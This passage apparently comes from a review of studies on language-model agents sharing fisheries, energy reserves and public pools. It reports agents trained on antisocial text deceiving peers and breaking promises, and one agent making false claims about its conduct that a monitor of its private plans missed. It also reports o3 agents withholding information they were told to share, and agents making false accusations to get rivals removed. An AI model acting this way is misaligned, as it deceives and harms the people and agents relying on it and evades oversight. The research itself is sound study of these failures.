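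The planner keeps the reserve at or above half of capacity in all four conditions, even with a discount factor γ of 0.90. The selfish users do this only if they are patient enough. The table gives their reserve gap. The reserve regrows quickly in the last row, but the group needs 16.2 kWh a round, so ρ is also 1.2 there.

| Condition | γ = 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
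| ρ = 1.1 | 0.356 | 0.211 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| ρ = 1.2 | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.326 | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| ρ = 1.2, fast regrowth | 0.193 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, GPT's gaps fall between those of selfish users with γ = 0.91 and γ = 0.92, Gemini's fall between those of selfish users with γ = 0.90 and γ = 0.91, and Grok's are close to those of selfish users with γ = 0.90.

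### Short-sighted or selfish?

Selfishness alone does not explain the depletion, since selfish users who care about all 24 rounds avoid it. The agents also did badly by their own selfish goal. In the scarcest condition, each would have received more energy if the group had held back. Giving up half a kilowatt-hour every night would have meant a loss of about 12 kWh each over the run, whereas agents that never economise give up nothing for 13 rounds and then lose about 28 kWh each.

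As with the four boats, however, a user may want the group to hold back without being willing to do so alone. The open-access calculation includes the temptation to let others economise, but it gives only one stable outcome. There may be others in which even patient users empty the reserve because each expects the rest to. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that poor planning, partial understanding of regrowth and failure to coordinate could all produce the same decline. Short-sightedness best describes what the groups did, but the cause could still be distrust or confusion.

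The matching figures also do not mean that GPT has an internal discount factor of 0.91, and the researchers warn against inferring one. Selfish users with γ = 0.90 leave the same gaps as agents that never economise, so the gaps cannot distinguish an agent that weighs the future at 0.90 from one that ignores it.

The match also disappears in the fast-regrowth condition, where the gaps were 0.63 for GPT and Gemini and 0.72 for Grok, more than three times the 0.193 gap for selfish users with γ = 0.90. A model with a fixed degree of impatience should look about equally impatient in both versions of the game.

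Direct tests of time preference also cast doubt on the idea that models have a stable inner discount factor. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave two small Qwen models a standard questionnaire about money now or later, and the models' answers looked several times more patient than people's. They then raised the later sum step by step to find where each model would switch to waiting. When told to reason first, the smaller model still preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that most models' choices between sooner and later rewards do not fit consistent discounting.

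In another test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Mini had to choose between a payment in six months and a larger one in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. In at least 95% of cases, it chose the payment that would arrive in time. So the model can take the future into account when a question states the dates. The energy agents, however, had to notice unprompted that a shortage was coming, much as GovSim's agents had to work out the safe catch.

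### What the prompt reveals about regrowth

The agents have some of the information they need. The prompt includes a warning that heavy use lowers the reserve's future capacity for everyone, and it gives the current level and expected inflow each round. Each agent also knows that the other three have the same role. It could multiply its own shortfall of 2.75 kWh by four, compare the resulting 11 kWh with an inflow of about 9 kWh, and conclude that the reserve will shrink.

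But the prompt's description of regrowth, "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", could mislead a careful reader. Read literally, it suggests that an emptier reserve refills faster. That is true only down to half of capacity. Below that, inflow shrinks again, which the prompt does not mention. An agent without a record of earlier rounds cannot see the inflow figure falling either. The prompt also refers to a "safe floor" without giving its level.

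An agent that believed the literal wording would have good reason to let the reserve run low. People make similar mistakes even without competitors. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (Moxnes, 1998), 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, each managed a simulated fish stock alone. They invested in far too many boats and left the stock 15% below its best level on average. Moxnes thought they had probably misread how the stock responds to fishing.

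Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used one prompt throughout, so we can't tell from their results whether the agents were impatient or misunderstood the rule. An easy test would be to add one sentence to the prompt explaining that inflow also falls when the reserve is less than half full. GovSim's results changed a great deal when only the story around the numbers changed, so a plainer description of the rule might well change the results here too.

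### More reasoning helped one model

Those runs used low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model reasons before it answers. The researchers repeated the scarcest condition at high effort, again with ten runs per model.

| Model | Reserve gap, low effort | Reserve gap, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.455 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.576 | 0.581 |

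Gemini's improvement is far too large to be chance. GPT's gap grew, but chance could explain the increase (p = 0.165), and Grok's stayed at the level expected of agents that never economise. Even Gemini's average reserve fell below half of capacity at some point. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers doubled the output limit for GPT and Gemini at high effort but kept Grok's the same. The researchers do not report what Gemini's agents did differently, so it is unclear whether the agents anticipated the shortage or only reacted to it sooner.

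Two of the three models are small. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* presents GPT-5.4 mini as a faster, cheaper relative of GPT-5.4, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes that model as the most cost-efficient of its series. The result for Grok 4.3, which drained the reserve fastest, is harder to dismiss as that of a small model. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* lists it as xAI's latest flagship and gives its release date as May 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that its successor, Grok 4.5, came out that July.

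## Whether newer and better-reasoning models show more restraint

More reasoning saved Gemini's energy reserve but didn't help Grok's, and results from other experiments with newer models are similarly mixed. The results depend mostly on the kind of game. In the lake fishing simulation, newer models and models trained to reason have usually kept more fish alive, but in games where an agent has to give something up for the group, models trained to reason have often given less.

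### Repeating the lake experiment

Curvo and colleagues repeated only the lake scenario, with eight of the original 16 models and three runs per model. As in the original study, only GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo kept the fish from running out. Adding a sentence about what happens if everyone overfishes again helped most models, and GPT-3.5's groups lasted twelve months instead of one.

The researchers then tried four models that Piatti and colleagues had not tested. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from December 2024, kept the lake's fish alive in every run and caught 119 of a possible 120 tons each. Agents running on GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, emptied the lake in the first month without the added sentence but caught the full 120 tons each with it. Two small Qwen2.5 models also failed without the sentence. Wording still affected DeepSeek-V3, the best of the models.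 When the researchers translated the instructions into Japanese, its agents kept the fish alive but caught only 86 tons each.

A model's success among copies of itself is a poor guide to how well it copes with a careless partner. In mixed groups, GPT-4o mini typically took 20 tons in the first month, before anyone could object. In one transcript, a GPT-4o mini agent explains that it did this to get ahead and agrees to take 10 tons from then on. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o mini agent still survived every run. With two GPT-4o mini agents, only one run in three survived, and with three or four, none did. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o mini agent lasted less than four months on average, although groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents never failed.

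Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed task, in which five housemates share a home where trash piles up and each has to spend time removing it before the house becomes unlivable. Eight of the eleven models kept the house livable in every run, while three of the same eleven succeeded in every run of the lake task. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also noticed that agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which never happened in the lake task.

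A simpler explanation is that some models tend to pick large numbers. In both versions the agents decide how much to remove, so a model with this tendency would empty the lake in one and clear the trash from the house in the other. Llama-2-13B emptied the lake at once and passed the trash test every time, which fits this tendency at least as well as it fits a sense of responsibility for chores.

### Small models that learned to reason

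A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, repeated the original experiment, largely confirmed its results about model size, and added several newer models, including DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, and a smaller model trained on R1's answers. The models with reasoning training did better than general models of similar size but used more computing power. Older models gained a lot from being given an explicit limit, while newer models coped better than older ones when they had to infer it.

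Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested small open models and disputed the claim that only the largest models can sustain the lake. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, another model that learned from R1, sustained it with 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Llama-3-70B has five times as many parameters and failed every run in the original study.

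The results for these small models also suggest, but do not settle, that the universalization sentence helps mainly through the number in it rather than its moral question. Other prompts that stated a number also did better than abstract ethical ones. The main obstacle for these models at the lake was therefore working out the limit, which training in reasoning helps them do.

### Lake results from 2026

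As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from the standard lake simulation for any of the largest models released that year. Recent papers use older or restricted models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and *Social Priors* (2026) switches off the models' built-in thinking in its lake runs. Rehm used some newer models, but in a version of the lake where agents can also starve.

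The closest result comes from *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model from February 2026, in 50 games per scenario without discussion. The table gives the average share of the twelve months that the resource lasted, not the share of runs in which it survived.

| What each agent does before choosing | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
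| Considers the situation | 46.5% | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| Predicts what the others will do | 63.3% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Follows a template for dividing the work | 99.0% | 72.0% | 84.5% |

The plain agents lasted between five and six months in the lake simulation, while GPT-4o, tested two years earlier, lasted all twelve without communicating. The prompts differed, so this doesn't prove that the newer model is worse, but newer models don't necessarily show restraint.

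Yuan and colleagues argue that an agent expecting the others to fish heavily has a reason to fish first. Agents using one method of inferring one another's intentions did ruin the river in the first month of every game. But plain prediction helped at the lake, so thinking about the others is not always harmful.

The template in the last row has each agent check whether anything it takes becomes unavailable to the others and, if so, divide the resource into separate shares. This nearly specifies what the agents should do, so the 99% is only weak evidence that the model would think of a sensible plan on its own, though it is good evidence that the model can carry one out.

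In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents in a small fishing game announce a catch and then choose one, and the lake is safe if the total is nine fish or fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once announced that it would take none but took five, because the others had taken none and five was safe. Another time it announced two but took none, in case the total went over nine. It broke its word both times without endangering the lake, so an agent can be dishonest and still show restraint.

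### Why reasoning can reduce contributions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied giving to a shared pool instead of taking from one. Seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. A round goes like this:

1. Each agent joins either a group that allows sanctions or one that does not.
2. It receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the members, whatever each of them gave.
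3. Members of the group with sanctions can spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and a token spent on a punishment takes three away.

The agents cannot talk. They see what everyone did in earlier rounds, but the program changes the names each round, so no agent can build a reputation. The prompt gives the rules but no goal. Each agent ends the round with 52 tokens if all seven join the same group and contribute everything, or 40 if nobody contributes. Both totals include the 20 tokens for sanctions.

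The table counts an agent as a free-rider in a round if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
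| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The first four are ordinary models, and the rest are early reasoning models from OpenAI. In the experiment that this game copies, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found four patterns of play. The ordinary models' contributions rose or stayed high. Contributions from o1-mini fell to zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept giving about 10 tokens whatever happened. Both o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between contributing and free-riding.

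An agent that considers only its own payoff can quickly find a reason to contribute nothing. In a group of seven, each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens. The contributor gets back 0.23 and so loses 0.77, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. In the group without sanctions, one o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

The threat of punishment can make contributing the better choice even for a selfish agent. An agent that keeps all 20 tokens gains 15.4, but it loses 18 if each of the other six members spends one token to punish it. However, every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas the human players did the opposite, so agents faced a weaker threat of punishment.

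The argument for giving nothing is correct for one agent in one round, but all seven agents are copies of the same model and tend to reach the same conclusion. o1-mini's agents earned 39.8 tokens per round, while GPT-4o's earned 48.1. Thinking about one's own income leads to a better result at the lake, because an agent with a long-term goal needs fish next month, while a contributed token brings its owner nothing later unless the others respond to it.

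The study does not isolate the effect of reasoning very well. The two kinds of model differ in many other ways, and there was only one run each for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort. o3-mini, the only model tested at several levels of effort, contributed more on average as its effort increased. At high effort, its agents still earned only 37 tokens per round, less than if they had all done nothing, because punishments destroyed more than the contributions added.

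In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) asked GPT-4o to reason step by step in a public goods game. They also compared pairs of models with and without reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, across six games. They found that reasoning models consistently cooperated less.

### Cooperation in later models

Later studies mostly use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0, so a player always scores more points by defecting, whatever the other does.

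Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that six recent models always defected when they played this and similar games only once, regardless of the models' size or whether they reasoned first. Defecting was the right choice because the researchers had given the models selfish goals.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a game in which cooperating always gives the higher payoff. The reasoning models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2) cooperated every time, but the non-reasoning models did not. In the main experiment, the reasoning models also reacted more strongly to their partner's strategy. This suggests that reasoning makes models more likely to follow the incentives, whether those favour cooperating or defecting.

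How much a model cooperates seems to depend more on its developer than on its reasoning ability. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in repeated games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer predicted the rate better than size, generation or reasoning ability did. Newer models did not consistently cooperate more or less than older ones. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 mini, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

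Affonso's figures also weaken the case that reasoning itself makes models selfish. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 39% and 40% either way.

The highest and lowest cooperation rates are only partly comparable, because the large models played only against fixed strategies, while the small models also played one another. But the difference in opponents does not explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, since it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had just cooperated.

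### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies agents that, unlike contributors to a public good, can contribute without giving anything up. Ten copies of a model work for the same company for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with some of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A finished task earns $10,000.

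On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit tasks any number of times. The sender keeps a copy of every piece it sends, and a public directory lists who holds what. Every agent has instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and cooperate with the others.

The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others ask for and submit each task as soon as possible. Requests made in one round lead to finished tasks in the next, so each agent can finish two tasks every two rounds. Ten agents can therefore finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more because the agents gradually collect pieces they will need later.

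A group may fall short because its agents cannot do the work (a failure of competence) or because they could help but do not (a failure of cooperation). To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange. In one version, a program answers every request truthfully, so the agents only have to ask and submit. In the other, the program makes all the requests, so the agents only have to answer and submit. The table shows the share of 204 tasks finished, averaged over five runs with models from 2025.

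| Model | Nothing automated | Sharing automated | Requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 76% | 71% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 95% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 26% | 86% |
| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 14% | 30% |

o3's agents were very good at asking for information and finishing tasks, but their groups broke down when they had to supply one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It shared readily but was poor at requesting and submitting.

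The agents' private notes support the view that o3 was withholding information on purpose. About 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding, bargaining power or putting the agent's own tasks first, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information would make "a great bargaining chip", although the agent had nothing to gain by bargaining.

Besides withholding, o3's agents often failed to submit tasks that were ready. With requests automated, they answered 62% of requests but submitted only 43% of the tasks for which they had every piece. They submitted all such tasks when sharing was automated, so they were able to do it. Perhaps handling incoming requests interfered with submitting their own tasks.

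Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini as uncooperative, but on much weaker evidence. Automating the requests should help a willing group, yet o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17%. However, the program asks every holder for every missing piece in every round, which means far more messages, and the agents may simply have lost track. The share of finished tasks they submitted fell from 95% to 61%, and only 0.1% of their notes mentioned withholding or bargaining.

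The researchers tried three simple remedies. The first spelled out the best policy in the instructions. The second paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece it shared. The third hid the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes, in case comparison with the others was making the agents competitive.

| Model | No remedy | Explicit instructions | Sharing bonus | Information hidden |
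|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, a much larger increase than the instructions produced. The instructions had already told o3's agents to care about the group's revenue, so this fits the idea that they were paying attention to their own revenue. Even with the bonus, they finished only half of what was possible. Hiding information helped GPT-5 mini and o3-mini, made little difference to o3, and reduced how much Claude Sonnet 4's agents finished.

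The eight models' general ability, as measured by a popular chatbot ranking, had almost no correlation with how much they finished (r = 0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate positive or negative correlation.

Information also differs from fish because sending it doesn't reduce the amount left for others. The experiment tests whether agents are willing to help, not whether they can restrain themselves, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's high score does not mean that it would avoid overfishing a lake.

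### Miscalculating, undervaluing the future and not helping

An agent may harm its group because it miscalculates, gives too little weight to the future, or does not help even when it knows how. Each cause needs a different remedy.

Of the possible causes of overfishing, miscalculation has the clearest evidence. If an agent has the right goal but cannot work out the safe catch, telling it the number should be enough to fix the problem, and it was for GPT-4o mini. The gains from reasoning training in the fishing simulation also support this explanation. Miscalculation is also the problem most likely to disappear as models improve, although Llama-3-70B could calculate the limit and still overfished until the prompt reminded it.

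It is harder to show that agents undervalue the future. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found a decline that looks like impatience, but their agents may have misunderstood how the reserve refills. Affonso's results show that some models take the future into account. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth of ten rounds and never in the last, when the other player could no longer retaliate. A cleaner test would give agents the safe catch and vary only how long they expect to keep fishing.

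o3's withholding is the best evidence of agents not helping. Sharing cost them nothing, so patience could not have been the problem, and they performed almost perfectly when the program did the sharing for them. The free-riding in the public goods game is more ambiguous, because the prompt never asked the agents to care about the group. An o1-mini agent that kept its tokens may have been pursuing a goal that it had to guess.

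## Selfish members, penalties and rules made by the group

One agent that keeps taking too much can make a lake's fish stock collapse, even if the rest of the group is careful. In the 2024 newcomer test, every group at the lake survived, partly because the selfish newcomer cut its catch after the first month. Researchers have since tested groups with members less willing to cut back, and have given the other agents ways to respond, including complaining, voting and writing their own laws.

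### One antisocial agent among four careful ones

*Social Priors*, published in October 2026, creates the bad member through training rather than instructions. The researchers generated about 12,000 articles, policy briefs and forum threads in which people mostly use AI chatbots to exploit others, and trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, on them. They trained a second copy on matching documents in which people mostly use chatbots to help others. Then they put one of the trained agents into the standard lake simulation with four reference agents, which were copies of the same model trained on neither set.

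The antisocial agent caught 23 tons in the first month on average, while each of the others caught 10. None of the groups that included it reached the twelfth month.

| Group | Runs that reached month 12 | Average months | Average catch per agent (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reference agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 113 |
| Four reference, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 | 109 |
| Four reference, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 | 34 |
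| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 | 82 |
| Five antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 | 20 |

Training on the synthetic documents seems to make the model somewhat worse at the game whatever they contain, since groups of five prosocial agents failed in 9 of 15 runs. But a single prosocial agent did almost no harm, so the antisocial content must account for most of the damage in the third row. The antisocial agent also did badly, since the published averages imply that it caught about 60 tons before the lake collapsed, roughly half of what an agent caught in a healthy group.

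Agents write down their reasoning privately before they fish. In all 15 runs, the antisocial agent's first private plan included misleading the others, and in 82% of cases it then asked for more fish than it had just promised to take. In one run it chose 12 tons despite an agreed limit of 10, reasoning that the difference was "small enough to be dismissed as a minor oversight or a rounding error".

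The other agents noticed the large catches and objected, but they were easily persuaded. In another run, the antisocial agent caught 25 tons, said it had not meant to upset the balance, and suggested a limit of 15 tons each, which the group accepted. The lake held only 70 tons by then, so a safe catch was 7 tons each, and five catches of 15 tons would have exceeded the whole stock. The following month the antisocial agent asked for 25 tons again, and the other four asked for a total of 46, which would have been overfishing even if the antisocial agent had taken nothing.

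An agent can also ruin a lake without planning to deceive anyone. The researchers trained another copy of the model on text about AI systems that misbehave. In groups with four reference agents, this copy never wrote a plan to mislead anyone, described nearly all its catches as cooperative and usually kept its promises. It did make false claims about its own conduct in 9 of 15 runs. Ten of the 15 groups still collapsed, and a monitor that searched the private plans for deception would have found none.

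### Assigned friends and enemies

A prompt that makes the agents enemies can have a similar effect without special training. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, from August 2026, adds a list of relationships to each agent's instructions. In one version, a score of 1 between two agents means kindness and affection, and −1 means hostility and resentment. Other versions describe how much the agents trust one another's statements or follow one another's proposals. Every agent sees all the scores and is told to consider them in every decision.

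The researchers combined survival, catch, equality and overuse into a score out of 100. With GPT-4.1, groups of three agents scored about 80 points higher when all ties were positive than when all were negative. Across four models and three types of relationship, groups with positive ties scored clearly higher in 10 of 12 comparisons. The other two, both with Qwen-3-32B, showed no clear difference.

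Positive ties look less useful when compared with a prompt that mentions no relationships. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 did about as well without them, so its large gap between positive and hostile ties probably reflects the harm done by hostility. Positive ties raised Llama-3.3-70B's score by as much as 41 points, while GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen-3-32B gained in some configurations and lost in others. Even calling all the relationships neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons. Adding goodwill to the prompt is therefore unreliable, and it doesn't restrain a member whose owner writes a different prompt.

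### Returning the catch

*Restitution Over Deterrence*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tests a remedy that works even if the offender has no goodwill. In its fishing game, a single greedy outsider emptied the lake within two or three rounds, and social pressure from the other agents did not prevent it. The researchers then added a rule:

1. The agents fish, and the outsider takes far more than its share.
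2. The agents vote on whether to sanction it.
3. If a majority votes yes, the program immediately puts the sanctioned agent's catch back into the lake.

The rule improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight random seeds (p < 0.015). Expelling the outsider and returning the catch after a delay both worked less well.

The arithmetic of the GovSim lake suggests why. Suppose an outsider takes 40 tons from a full lake, four other agents take 10 tons each, and the group can respond before the fish breed.

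| Response | Left to breed (tons) | In the lake next month (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine the outsider | 20 | 40 |
| Expel the outsider | 20 | 40 |
| Return its catch at once | 60 | 100 |
| Return its catch a month later | 20 | 80, including the 40 returned |

A fine takes money from the outsider but doesn't put any fish back in the lake. Expelling the outsider prevents another large catch, but the remaining four agents have to fish very little until the lake recovers. If the group returns the 40-ton catch a month late, those fish have missed a chance to breed.

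Returning the catch also penalizes the outsider, who ends the month with nothing. But the rule protects the lake even if the penalty doesn't deter it, because the others can vote to return the catch if the outsider takes 40 tons again.

A fine, by contrast, helps only if it changes what the offender does next, and language models may respond to penalties differently from people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares models with people in a public goods game. When players could pay to punish one another, people contributed about 12 tokens more in the final round, while the models contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less. Agents that contributed more also received more punishment, which gave them no reason to contribute.

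In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. This makes the other models' result less surprising, since persuasion works only if the agents are good at it and the outsider responds to it.

The vote has two limits. A program can put fish back alive, which no real fishery can do, and the rule protects the lake only if most members vote against the right agent.

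### When bad members can accuse good ones

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested penalties in groups where half the members were bad. Their fishery has 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 agents and a lake that holds 3,000 fish. The stock regrows logistically with r = 0.3, by at most 225 fish per round. The largest sustainable share is therefore about 56 fish per agent in a group of four but only 11 in a group of 20. Each agent can take up to 100 fish per round. If every agent took the maximum, the lake would last twelve rounds with four agents but only one with 20.

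Under their guidelines, the agents should fish sustainably and report their catches honestly. They see everyone's catch and can send messages and report other agents for breaking the guidelines. If the program removes an agent, that agent earns nothing for the rest of the simulation.

All the agents ran on Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, an open model. Ye and Steinhardt created some of the bad agents by training the model on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to fishing. They created others with prompts. The mildest told the agent to win at all costs, and stronger ones hinted at misusing reports or openly told it to.

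They compared five ways of handling reports:

- **Remove at once:** the program removes every agent that anyone reports.
- **Check first:** a very small language model checks the report, and the program removes the accused agent only if the check confirms it.
- **Punish false reports:** the program also removes the reporter if the check rejects the report.
- **Track records:** reports count for more if they come from agents whose earlier reports were accurate. The program runs a check only when the reports against an agent carry enough weight.
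- **Growing penalties:** the same, except that each further false report costs the reporter more credibility than the last.

The track record is a simple fraction. An agent with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones has a reliability of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3, just enough for its report to trigger a check. An agent can protect this rating by mixing true and false reports. After ten of each, its reliability is still 0.52. The last method replaces f, the number of false reports, with k(1 + 2 + … + f), where k sets how harsh the penalty is. With k = 3, the same agent's reliability falls to 0.07, and the program largely ignores the agent.

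To score a method, Ye and Steinhardt compared the share of rule-breakers it removed with the share of rule-abiding agents it removed. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. These are the scores in the fishery:

| Method | Bad through training | Told to win at all costs | Hinted to misuse reports | Told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove at once | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
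| Check first | 3.76 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Punish false reports | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| Track records | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Growing penalties | 4.47 | 1.91 | 1.77 | 2.23 |

The agents whose bad behavior came from training mostly filed accurate reports in the fishery, so even immediate removal worked fairly well. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that these agents had a selfish reason to be truthful, because another heavy fisher leaves them fewer fish. In two other settings, where agents competed as marketers or chatbots, the same training led to many false reports against rivals.

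The agents told to win at all costs accused almost everyone. When accused agents were removed immediately, the fishery simulation ended within three rounds because hardly any agents were left to fish. An open reporting system that doesn't check reports can therefore destroy a group faster than overfishing does.

No method was best in every column. The method with growing penalties came first or second in 11 of 12 comparisons across the three settings, so it is a sensible choice when nobody knows what kind of bad agent to expect. But the scores measure whether the right agents had to leave, not how many fish survived, and they don't separate groups of four from groups of 20. They are good evidence about how to keep members from abusing a penalty, but only weak evidence that removing agents preserves the fish.

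### Leaders who cannot set the catch

A leader might coordinate a group without punishing anyone. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds leaders to GovSim. Groups of eight or 20 agents fish for up to six rounds. After each round, the remaining stock multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3, so the agents cannot know exactly how much they can safely catch.

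In groups with elections, four candidates each write a plan at the start of every round, and the other agents vote for one of them. All the agents then choose their catches privately, with the winner's plan in their instructions. The leader sees who caught what, reports to the group and opens the discussion, but cannot set anyone's catch.

Each candidate has an assigned personality. An altruistic candidate puts the group's income above its own, and a prosocial one mainly aims for the group to do well. An individualistic candidate focuses on its own income, while a competitive one also aims for the others to earn less. In groups with a fixed leader, one agent with one of these personalities leads throughout. The table gives the results for eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

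| Leader | Average rounds survived (of 6) | Survival rate | Group's total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0% | 118 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 63% | 179 |
| Fixed, average of all four types | 3.8 | 53% | 167 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 5.8 | 90% | 221 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 5.2 | 80% | 182 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 3.2 | 40% | 165 |
| Fixed, competitive | 1.1 | 0% | 101 |

Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more than groups without a leader and survived 129% longer. They also caught 17% more than groups with fixed leaders and survived 35% longer. The fixed-leader figure is an average over good and terrible leaders, so it shows that electing a leader works better than picking one at random. In the eight-agent groups above, a fixed prosocial leader did better than an elected one.

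With 20 GPT-4.1 agents, every group without a leader collapsed in the first round. When groups elected leaders, 90% survived, and all groups with a fixed prosocial leader survived. One set of elected groups caught more than the groups with the prosocial leader, 207 units against 173, even though most of its candidates were self-interested.

Part of the benefit of elections may come from who is in the group. Groups with elections include four agents with assigned personalities, some of whom catch very little whether or not they win, while leaderless groups have no such agents. The group with a fixed prosocial leader is better evidence that leadership matters, because only one of its eight agents differs from those in the leaderless group. That agent's restraint alone could not have made the stock last almost four more rounds, so the other seven must have taken less too.

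Voters generally favoured prosocial and altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes. But candidates that lost could still fish as they liked. When the instructions allowed deception, GPT-4o groups with mostly self-interested candidates lasted only 1.8 rounds on average. The competitive candidates took almost 24 units per round, about four times a safe share.

A leader with the power to fine members could address this, but *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) points out that fines may stop working if the leader can profit privately from the members it is supposed to punish.

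### Laws the agents write themselves

Rehm went further and let the agents make rules that bind everyone. They fish on the modified GovSim lake described earlier, where an agent starves if its catch and savings fall short of 7 units a round. After fishing, a group can change the rules:

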